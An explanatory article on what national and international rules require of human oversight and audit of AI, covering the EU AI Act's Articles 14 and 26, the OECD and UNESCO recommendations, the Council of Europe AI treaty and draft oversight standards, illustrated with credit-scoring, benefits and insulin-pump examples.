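# Human oversight and audit of AI: what national and supranational guidance requires and how far it binds

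## What do "human in the loop", "audit" and "assurance" mean for AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is supervision by people who can understand, correct and stop an AI system, to reduce the risk of harm. An audit of AI examines such a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. Governments, regulators and international bodies now ask for both in their rules for software that helps to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. The terms are older than these rules. "Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" come from engineering and military planning, "audit" and "assurance" from accounting, and "certification" and "conformity assessment" from product safety. In AI policy, these terms have kept some of their old meanings and gained new ones, so two documents can use the same phrase for different arrangements.

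Suppose a software company builds a credit-scoring model that takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a number estimating the risk that the applicant will not repay. A bank buys the model and runs it on every loan application, and a loan officer sees the score before the bank answers. Under the definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI statute, the software company is the *provider* because it developed the system and places it on the market under its own name. The bank is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority. A bank that built a model for itself would be both. Credit scoring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, the category that carries its main duties.

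### In the loop, on the loop, in command

European policy takes its three basic phrases from *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The European Commission appointed the group, which presented the guidelines in April 2019 after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft.

A *human in the loop* can intervene in every decision cycle. At the bank, this is the officer who sees the system's score and accepts or refuses each application. The experts added that in many cases such involvement is neither possible nor desirable. A lender that answers online applications within seconds is one example. A *human on the loop* can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it once it runs. At the bank, the system would accept and refuse applications on its own, while a risk team watches the refusal rates and steps in when they look wrong. A *human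 in command* oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. Whether or not an officer reads each file, the bank's credit committee might hold this role, and could allow the system for credit cards but forbid it for mortgages.

Later writers have not kept to these definitions. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, repeats them closely in the introduction to its guide on human oversight, but about twenty pages later it redefines "in the loop" and "on the loop" by timing. A person in the loop acts *ex ante*, validating each action before it happens. A person on the loop acts *ex post*, and can reverse an action the system has already taken by itself. AESIA usually recommends the *ex ante* arrangement for high-risk uses and is wary of the other, because a violation of someone's fundamental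 rights may be hard to undo. That concern is reasonable, but the new definition of "on the loop" omits the live monitoring that the 2019 experts had in mind. A bank that reports "a human on the loop" could therefore mean either that someone monitors the system as it runs or that someone can reverse its actions afterwards.

In the least troublesome usage, a person "in the loop" directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs. A person "on the loop" monitors the running system and can intervene, but does not approve each output.

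### A gate or a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes classifying human oversight by its causal role, in effect by asking whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and the role is *constitutive*, because the human act forms part of the decision. If the system produces decisions by default but a person could still prevent, change or override them, that person is on the loop and the role is *corrective*. The paper compares the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch. At the bank, a refusal that waits in a queue until the officer signs it must pass a gate, while one that goes out at noon unless somebody objects is subject only to a switch.

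An influential older scale of automation puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between the two levels, and the bank example supports this. When the officer is off sick, applicants wait if there is a gate, but get the machine's answer if there is only a switch.

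A corrective role can also come at different times:

- *Synchronous*: the risk team can step in before a decision takes effect. An evening review of the day's refusals, before the letters go out, still counts, because the length of the delay does not matter.
- *Asynchronous*: the team reads the logs every week and adjusts the system. This helps next week's applicants.
- *Anticipatory*: the bank sets limits beforehand, for instance that the system may never refuse someone with a short credit history by itself, and revises them in the light of experience.

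Only synchronous correction can change the outcome for the applicant whose case is being decided. Baum and Laux still expect anticipatory control to matter more for AI agents, which may act too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to react in time.

The test's result depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process, a weakness its inventors acknowledge. The loan officer is in the loop for the loan but not for the credit score, which the model produces alone. This distinction matters legally because the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A bank's statement that it has a human in the loop therefore means little unless the bank specifies which step it means.

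### Why presence is not oversight

Suppose a loan officer signs 300 scores a day and has never disagreed with one. The officer acts as a gate, because no loan goes through without the signature, but does not oversee the system. Baum and Laux argue that an overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and to intervene, and must be in a position to do so, in order to reduce the risks substantially. They therefore treat human oversight as a demanding form of the corrective role, and they interpret Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, in the same way.

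This conflicts less with AESIA's preference for a human in the loop than it seems to. AESIA is worried about harm that occurs before anyone has checked, while Baum and Laux are worried that the check will become a formality. Requiring approval from an attentive and properly equipped officer would address both concerns, and Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles. They warn, though, that an officer whose approval keeps the process moving is part of that process and may lack the distance to criticise it.

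Much of the difficulty comes from *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS says organisations should presume that the decision is automated and design oversight accordingly. It also distinguishes two terms that other texts use loosely. *Meaningful* oversight is active involvement that improves decisions, rather than a symbolic gesture. *Effective* oversight has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm.

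Even a diligent, sceptical officer can fall short of either standard. Some overseers lack the power to act. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. Other overseers lack time, or fear blame if they override a score that later proves right. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore lists workload quotas for each shift, written authority to override, and a right to halt the whole system without reprisal. But it also warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, its design is at fault and the organisation should not put it into production.

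Oversight can also be shared among several people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the *task layer*, where people and software do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene, and they divide oversight among several roles. At the bank, a senior officer might correct single decisions before they take effect, the model's developers might watch for scores that drift over months, and a compliance officer might enforce discrimination law. Gaube and colleagues judge the whole arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the right standard, but it is hard to apply because a bank rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

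### Audit of AI and AI in audit

Outside examination offers another check on the scoring system, and here the word "audit" has two uses that are easy to mix up.

An *audit of AI* is an examination of an AI system. An examiner checks the scoring model, or how the bank runs it, against stated criteria, such as an error rate, a rule against discrimination or a standard for record-keeping. The people who operate the system count as part of it. The EDPS asks for independent audits that cover the operators' role as well as the technology, for a record and analysis of every override, and for regular checks on a sample of decision logs, for example 10%.

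In *AI in audit*, the auditor uses AI as a tool. The accounting firm that audits the bank's annual accounts might run software over the entire loan book to pick out entries that deserve a closer look. The firm is then examining the accounts, and its criteria are accounting and auditing standards. Human oversight here concerns who on the audit team reviews what the tool flagged and who would notice what it missed. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, has its own definition of human in the loop for this setting.

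Both kinds of work can cover the same loans in the same month, but a clean result in one doesn't show that the other would also find no problems. The accounts may state the value of the bank's loans correctly while the scoring system rejects people who would have repaid.

### Who checks, and who may rely on the result

*Assurance* is the broadest term. It means evidence and a conclusion that let others rely on a claim, and audit is one form of it. British policy often uses the term more narrowly. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the UK's technology ministry published in September 2025, is about the market of independent firms that sell AI assurance. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), a summary from the chartered accountants' institute, says that what good AI assurance looks like is still an open question.

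*Certification* has a firmer meaning. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines it as an attestation by a third party, where an attestation is a statement that specified requirements have been shown to be met. A software company's attestation about its own product is called a *declaration*. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the definition of certification in its glossary entry *Certification*. Its entry *Attestation* includes a note from the same standard that the resulting assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

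The ISO/IEC 42001 standard covers AI management systems, meaning how an organisation runs its AI work, so a certificate under it does not show that the bank's scores are accurate. Somebody must also check the certifiers, which is called accreditation. After the roadmap appeared, UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, was still developing accreditation for certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

Standards bodies use *conformity assessment* as an umbrella term. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment* applies it to testing, inspection, certification and accreditation, whether the maker, the customer or an outsider does the work. The AI Act uses the term more narrowly, to mean the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. The provider may carry out this process itself.

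| Term | Who checks the scoring system | Against what | Who may rely on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of AI | The bank's own auditors or an outside examiner | Any stated criteria | Whoever ordered the audit, and the public if they publish it |
| Assurance | Often an independent firm | A specific claim, such as equal error rates for men and women | The people to whom the firm addresses its conclusion |
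| Certification | An independent certification body | A published standard | Anyone who sees the certificate, though without a legal guarantee |
| Conformity assessment under the AI Act | The provider or an outside body | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Buyers such as the bank, and the supervising authorities |

### Transparency, explainability, contestability

These checks are meant mainly for people other than the refused applicant. Her protection depends on three other properties. *Transparency* means people can find out that an AI system is in use, what it is for and how well it performs. *Explainability* means someone can give the reasons for a particular output in terms the listener can check. *Contestability* means an affected person can challenge an AI-assisted decision and have it reconsidered.

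Suppose the system marked her down for a debt she paid off two years ago. The EDPS notes that people may well not know that software scored them, and if she doesn't know, she has no reason to ask how it produced the score. If she knows about the score but nobody can explain it, she can complain only in general terms. If she learns the reason, she can send the receipt. In a similar example from AESIA, a system for family aid should let families learn why the office refused them and what change in their circumstances would have led to acceptance. The officer who reopens the file also needs information about the system to understand the score and correct it.

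The dependence runs in one direction only. A bank may describe its model in full and explain every refusal, and still offer no appeal.

### The kinds of text

Demands for oversight and audit appear in different types of documents. A *treaty* is an agreement between states, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes, such as the European Union's AI Act. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also a statute, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. A *directive to agencies* is a government's instruction to its own departments, so it would apply to a public loan office but not a private bank.

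A *technical standard* is a detailed specification that experts draft in committee. In December 2025 European standards bodies were still working on one for logging, transparency and human oversight. *Regulator's guidance* explains how an authority understands a rule or would like organisations to work. Examples are AESIA's guide and the EDPS checklist, which is intended for self-assessment and not as a formal test of compliance. A *voluntary commitment* is a promise that a company chooses to make, for instance to test its models before release.

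The 2019 guidelines were expert advice, and the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) described them as non-binding. Feedback on the guidelines had shown that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight, so the Commission argued for a regulatory framework as well. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its requirements include human oversight.

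## What have international bodies agreed about human oversight of AI?

Governments adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. UNESCO's members agreed on another in 2021, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty for signature in 2024. All three agreements address human oversight, but none yet legally requires a person to review AI-assisted decisions. The first two are non-binding recommendations. The treaty is not in force, and its drafters removed a right to human review during the negotiations.

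### Two recommendations

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, is meant for governments and for "AI actors", a term that covers both the developer of a credit-scoring model and the bank that runs it. Ministers last revised the text in May 2024. Four of its provisions concern oversight:

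- *Human agency* (1.2): AI actors should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse.
- *Explanation and challenge* (1.3): they should make people aware that they are dealing with AI, give plain information about what led to an output, and give anyone it harms the information needed to challenge it.
- *Override* (1.4): people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Ministers added this in 2024.
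- *Traceability* (1.5): AI actors should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions, so that someone can later analyse the outputs and answer questions about them.

A bank has the *capacity* for oversight if an officer could step in, even if none ever does. AI actors owe an explanation only "where feasible and useful", but that limit does not apply to the information people need to challenge an outcome. A developer who finds it infeasible to explain a score would therefore still owe the applicant enough information to contest it, which is hard to provide without an explanation.

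The Principles do not call for audits. Their closest provision is traceability, since an auditor cannot examine unrecorded decisions. OECD recommendations are also "not legally binding". Governments that adhere to them make a political commitment, which the OECD expects them to do their best to carry out. The recommendations can still influence courts indirectly.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives oversight more prominence than the OECD text does. It makes "human oversight and determination" a separate principle, alongside transparency and explainability, and responsibility and accountability, while the OECD text gives oversight as an example of a safeguard under a heading about human rights and democratic values. The UNESCO text also has much wider political backing, because all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science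 and culture, adopted it.

### What the treaty requires of states

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty, with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States and Japan. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the full text. The treaty imposes duties on states, which must then decide what to require of ministries and companies.

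Under Article 8, each state must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". Article 9 requires measures to ensure accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 14 covers remedies for human rights violations, including information for the people affected and a way to complain. Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where a system significantly affects someone's human rights. Article 26 also requires an independent national mechanism with enough powers and expertise to oversee compliance.

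Most of these are duties to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Council of Europe (2024) explains in the report accompanying the treaty that the drafters chose this phrase to let states rely on existing laws. Guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures can also count.

"Oversight" in Article 8 is also very broad. The explanatory report's examples include audit and certification programmes, supervisory authorities, ethical guidelines and public education. It adds that testing under Article 16, on risk management, may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. Audit is one option among many, so a state could plausibly satisfy Article 8 without anyone ever reviewing an individual decision.

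### How human review dropped out

The first drafts of the AI Framework Convention were much stricter, and *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (Amoroso, 2025) traces how the drafters weakened them. In December 2021 the preparatory committee wanted, at a minimum, a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system takes or informs. The committee chair's draft of June 2022 included a right to human review, a right to know that one is dealing with AI and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a person instead.

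By July 2023 the drafting group had removed the right to review. By December it had also removed the option of dealing with a person, leaving only a bracketed reference to the importance of human review, which was deleted at the final reading. In April 2024 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously urged ministers to restore human review, but they did not. The drafting group met in private, so the official record does not show who objected. Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed binding language on human involvement, and that other negotiators gave way to win signatures from outside Europe.

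Human oversight remains in the Council of Europe's explanatory report. Where a system takes or substantially informs decisions affecting human rights, the safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight", before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the overseers should have the competence, training and authority to do the job. But the report opens with a statement that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Amoroso concludes that it can help clarify the vague wording of Article 15, and that "should" means human oversight is the preferred safeguard but not a compulsory one.

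Amoroso still thinks that states may owe people human oversight under human rights law, because that law obliges states to actively protect people's rights and AI systems make strange errors that a person would often recognise. If the argument is right, it would also apply to states that never ratify the treaty. But it assumes that a human in the loop can prevent or soften most such errors, which automation bias makes doubtful.

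### Who has joined, and what they chose for companies

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, showed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. The signatories were fifteen member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. It cannot enter into force before February 2027, because at least three months must pass after the last ratification it needs.

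Even once in force, the treaty would treat public bodies and private companies differently. It applies in full to public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf, so it covers a software firm that screens claims for a benefits office. For other companies, Article 3 requires states to "address risks and impacts" but lets them choose how. A state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", which, according to the explanatory report, can include voluntary ones.

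States have already used this choice in different ways. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private actors, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying them. A bank's credit-scoring system could therefore come under the treaty's rules on remedies in Norway but only under a voluntary code in another member state. The Parliamentary Assembly, or PACE, welcomed the finished draft but recalled that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. The drafters expected states that do not apply the obligations to private actors to change their approach over time, but the treaty does not require this.

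States need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use. The treaty creates no court, and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining.

### HUDERIA, the risk and impact method

Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems, but does not set out a procedure. The committee that drafted the treaty provided one in HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee adopted the general methodology on 28 November 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page. In April 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) published an edition that adds the HUDERIA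 Model, a set of practical materials for carrying out the method.

A benefits office using HUDERIA to assess a claims-screening system would first describe what the system does and whom it affects. It would then look for risk factors, which are features of the system or its setting that make harm more likely, such as claimants being unable to wait months for a correction. The office would consult the people concerned, assess the possible harms in detail and plan how to reduce them. It would repeat the process later in case the system or its setting has changed.

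The OECD describes HUDERIA as legally non-binding in its catalogue of AI policies. The method sets goals and lets users decide how to reach them. Two offices could both follow it faithfully even if one required a human signature on every refusal and the other only checked samples once a month.

### What a refused claimant could expect

Suppose the office refuses a woman housing benefit after the system marks her claim as suspicious. The OECD Principles and the Council of Europe treaty would give her different things:

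| What she needs | OECD Principles | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|
| To know that AI was involved | AI actors should make people aware when they interact with AI | Notice if she deals with the system directly, and information about its use "where appropriate and applicable" |
| To know why | Plain information on the data, factors or logic, "where feasible and useful" | Enough information to contest the decision |
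| To challenge the result | Information that lets her challenge the output | The same information, and an effective way to complain to an authority |
| To have a person reconsider | Only a general capacity for human oversight | Nothing explicit in the articles, though the explanatory report recommends human review |
| Someone with a legal duty to provide this | Nobody | Her state, once the treaty binds it |

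UNESCO's principles on transparency and explainability, and on human oversight and determination, also bear on her case, but they too are without legal force.

The treaty would also allow her to challenge more than the OECD text would. The OECD text concerns a system's *output* (the suspicious mark), while Article 14 concerns the *decision* (the refusal) and, "where relevant and appropriate", the office's *use* of the system. This matters if the mark was technically correct but the office gave it too much weight, or if the office should never have used such a system for housing claims.

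However, the treaty protects her only if the system can "significantly affect human rights" and made or "substantially informed" the decision. The Council of Europe lets each state judge whether a case meets these conditions. If officials maintain that the mark was one factor among many, and national law accepts that as less than substantial, the office may not owe her the information she needs to show otherwise.

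### Can anyone audit against these texts?

Critics object that principles like these are too general to provide the stated criteria an audit needs. An auditor using the OECD Principles to assess the benefits office could ask whether it had a capacity for human oversight. But the Principles set no minimum time per file, no qualifications for reviewers and no criteria for failure, so an office with one trained reviewer for ten thousand claims might pass.

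The treaty's drafters say they wrote its principles "at a high level of generality" so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed. That is a fair reason for leaving out numbers, but it does not explain every omission. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the available negotiation documents and found that the drafters had lowered the treaty's level of protection. They had a more specific rule on human review and removed it.

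Standards committees are now trying to supply some of the detail. A trustworthiness group within the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, is drafting ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, a project that began in August 2023. A twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). In Germany, the public could comment until 16 February 2026, according to a notice from the national standards body, DIN's *Information technology* (2025). DIN still listed the document as a draft at the end of May.

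The draft covers human control and monitoring of AI systems throughout their life cycle, in organisations of every type. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts it among the standards meant to guide compliance testing. It could help an auditor decide what to look for, but it contains recommendations, not requirements, so a company could not be certified against it. Other standards cover certification, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems and ISO/IEC 42006 for the bodies that certify them.

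Defenders reply that the principles are meant to give later laws a common language. This claim is well supported for the definition of an AI system. The treaty repeats the OECD's definition almost word for word, and its drafters chose that wording to bring national rules closer together. The OECD says that the EU, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition. Stoyanova expects the treaty's principles to be similarly useful as a guide for interpreting and developing human rights standards.

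International bodies do not yet share a definition of oversight. In Article 8 of the treaty, the word covers audit programmes, public authorities and ethical guidelines. In the ISO/IEC draft, human oversight means that people control and monitor the system. If the benefits office paid for a yearly audit but otherwise let the software refuse claims unattended, it could report that it had oversight in the treaty's sense, but it would have little or none under the draft standard.

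## What does the EU AI Act require of human oversight?

Unlike the OECD Principles and the Council of Europe treaty, the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for companies as well as public bodies. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to do so. Article 14 requires prior human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

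### Oversight starts with the design

Under Article 14(1), providers must design high-risk systems, including their "human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This duty begins long before a sale, so the software company in the credit-scoring example could not deliver only a number and leave the bank to work out how a loan officer might question it. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a second AI system may help the overseer monitor the first but cannot replace the overseer.

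Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank's own losses on bad loans are not among these risks. The provider must consider both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as rushed loan officers treating the score as the decision. Under the same paragraph, oversight matters most where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Those requirements still apply in full, so a provider cannot use human oversight to compensate for failing to meet them.

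Article 14(3) requires two types of oversight measures, which must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider builds some into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that holds back a refusal until an officer has opened the file. The provider identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as a daily limit on files per officer. Since the provider may use "either one or both" types, a company that wants to save money on its interface could try to leave most of the measures to the deployer and describe them in the manual. The only limit Article 14 places on this is the general rule that measures must be commensurate with the risk.

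### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". At the bank, they would have to be able to:

- (a) understand what the scoring system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system recommends and a person decides;
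- (c) interpret a score correctly, with the help of the available tools;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The phrase "safe state" matters more for an insulin pump than for the bank's scoring system. Applications wait in a queue if the bank stops its system, but a patient may still need insulin after someone stops the pump.

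Ability (b) differs from the others because it describes a state of mind. A provider can supply an override button and test that it works, but it cannot ensure that an officer stays aware. A warning in the manual might satisfy the wording without changing how officers behave. More generally, the provider's duty is to enable oversight. If a well-equipped officer approves every score for a year without looking, the provider may have complied fully with Article 14, and any failure lies with the bank under Article 26.

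Much of the missing detail should come from a European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which the official standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. According to the scope statement in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which the Act calls providers. If it becomes a harmonised standard, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Oversight at first shared a draft with logging and transparency. By March 2026 it had moved to a separate part, which ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists as "Transparency and human oversight", and the August 2026 draft covers oversight alone.

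The draft costs at least €105.20, but the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free. The table matches the headings in that list to the five abilities, based on their wording. It also shows the measures that AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, suggests for each ability.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Headings in prEN 18229-3 | AESIA's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Training material for designated persons; alert-triggered intervention measures; continuous monitoring measures | Information on the system's capabilities and limits |
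| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias | Deliberate errors in tests; training |
| Interpret the output | Output interpretation support for designated persons | Language suited to each reader; explanations of what would have changed the result |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Disregard; override; reverse; retrospective review measures | A choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop |
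| Intervene or stop | Reaction timeframe; safe state transition | Immediate deactivation, with a plan for keeping the service going |

Article 14 does not explicitly address how fast an overseer must react or how much work one person can handle. The draft standard has headings for both, "Reaction timeframe" and "Overload and conflict", so it would add most to the law on these two points. It also has a heading for tests of automation bias, whereas the Act requires only awareness of that bias.

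The draft's three categories of oversight measures are retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Prior approval of each output is not among these headings, so all three describe what Baum and Laux call a "switch" rather than a "gate".

The German public enquiry on the draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, listed only one published standard for high-risk systems, on providers' quality management, and described the rest as still under development. The oversight standard could now move quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional, temporary measure for late AI standards that allows a draft to skip the formal vote if it passes its enquiry. The bodies then leave comments from the enquiry for the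 next version. If they use this route for prEN 18229-3, the first edition could contain a serious flaw that someone had already reported during the enquiry.

### Two people for a face match

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. If a football club scans the crowd for banned supporters and the system matches a man at the turnstile to a name on its list, Article 14(5) prohibits the club from acting on the match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

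The requirement that the two reviewers check separately is important because the second check may add little if the second reviewer can see that the first has already clicked "confirmed". The draft standard has one heading on mechanisms for reviewers' independence and another on technical means of preventing unreviewed identification outputs.

The two-person requirement does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone. It also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of biometric identification, so national legislatures will largely decide how often two people check a match. The rest of Article 14 still applies in these cases, and other articles forbid the police to take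 a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match.

Article 14(5) requires approval before any action, but only for one kind of system. This is good evidence that the legislators did not mean the rest of Article 14 to require it for credit scores, job applications or benefit claims.

### Logs, instructions and people

To use the five abilities, an overseer needs records of what the system did, an explanation of how it should behave and the authority to act. Other articles of the Act are meant to provide these.

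Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified each match. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the action the responsible person took, so that a supervisor can see how often, and in which cases, officials disagree with the system. The companion draft on logging, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to enquiry in May 2026.

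Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions covering the system's capabilities, limits, accuracy and known risks, along with the oversight measures. Someone whose application is refused does not receive these instructions and has to rely on separate rights, such as the right to an explanation in Article 86.

*People.* Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, lists other tasks that the article gives deployers:

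- operating the system according to its instructions;
- putting the oversight measures into practice;
- making sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but, like Article 14, sets no qualification for them and no minimum time per case. Article 4, the Act's general rule on training, has become weaker. It used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. A bank could perhaps meet Article 4 by offering its staff an online course, but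 it would breach Article 26 if the officer overseeing its credit scores still did not understand them after taking the course.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who could be harmed and how, what human oversight they will put in place, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products already on sale. The bank's notification would give someone outside the company their first written account of who oversees the scoring system.

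The form for this assessment is still a draft. The European Commission's AI Office published a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026 for comment until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It also sought deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. Once the form is final, deployers will have to use it and update their answers when circumstances change. The Digital Omnibus lets them reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment they have already written under data protection law, but an assessment of how an office stores and shares personal data may contain very little about whether its officials can overrule the software.

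### A benefits office and an insulin pump

AESIA's guide on human oversight came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies tested how to comply with the Act. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA describes it as practical help until harmonised standards arrive. It dates from 10 December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus became law. It works through two invented cases, which show what Article 14 might involve in practice better than the article's wording does.

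In the benefits case, a system analyses families' applications for aid, predicts which families face social exclusion and proposes an amount. The responsible official would see, in plain language, whether the proposals comply with aid policy, how accurate past predictions were and whether similar families received similar treatment. Technical staff would receive the same information in technical form. AESIA recommends a human in the loop here because the decision can wait and matters a great deal to the family. The official reviews applications one by one and sets the final amount.

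In the second case, a smart insulin pump collects a patient's blood values and proposes the next dose. A doctor approves or adjusts the dose before the patient loads the pump and takes it. A team with medical and technical members monitors the readings and handles alerts from the system or the patient. Doctors, technicians and patients all receive training, with special attention when there is new data or a new version of the model. AESIA puts a human in the loop here because a wrong dose that took effect at once could endanger the patient's health.

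The guide's most original proposal is a *forced error* mode for testing automation bias. It works as follows:

1. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs.
2. The deployer switches it on in a test environment with realistic cases, before launch or as a training exercise.
3. The system proposes, for example, an amount of aid that doesn't fit the family's income and needs, or an unsuitable dose of insulin.
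4. The official or doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right answer.
5. The deployer analyses the responses to judge how well these people can oversee the system.

This mode turns the vague requirement to "remain aware" of automation bias into something an organisation can measure. An office could report that its officials caught 18 of 20 planted errors, and a supervisor could ask about the other two. But AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. That restriction is sensible where insulin is involved, but officials who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they do in their ordinary work, so the result is likely to overstate how many errors they usually catch.

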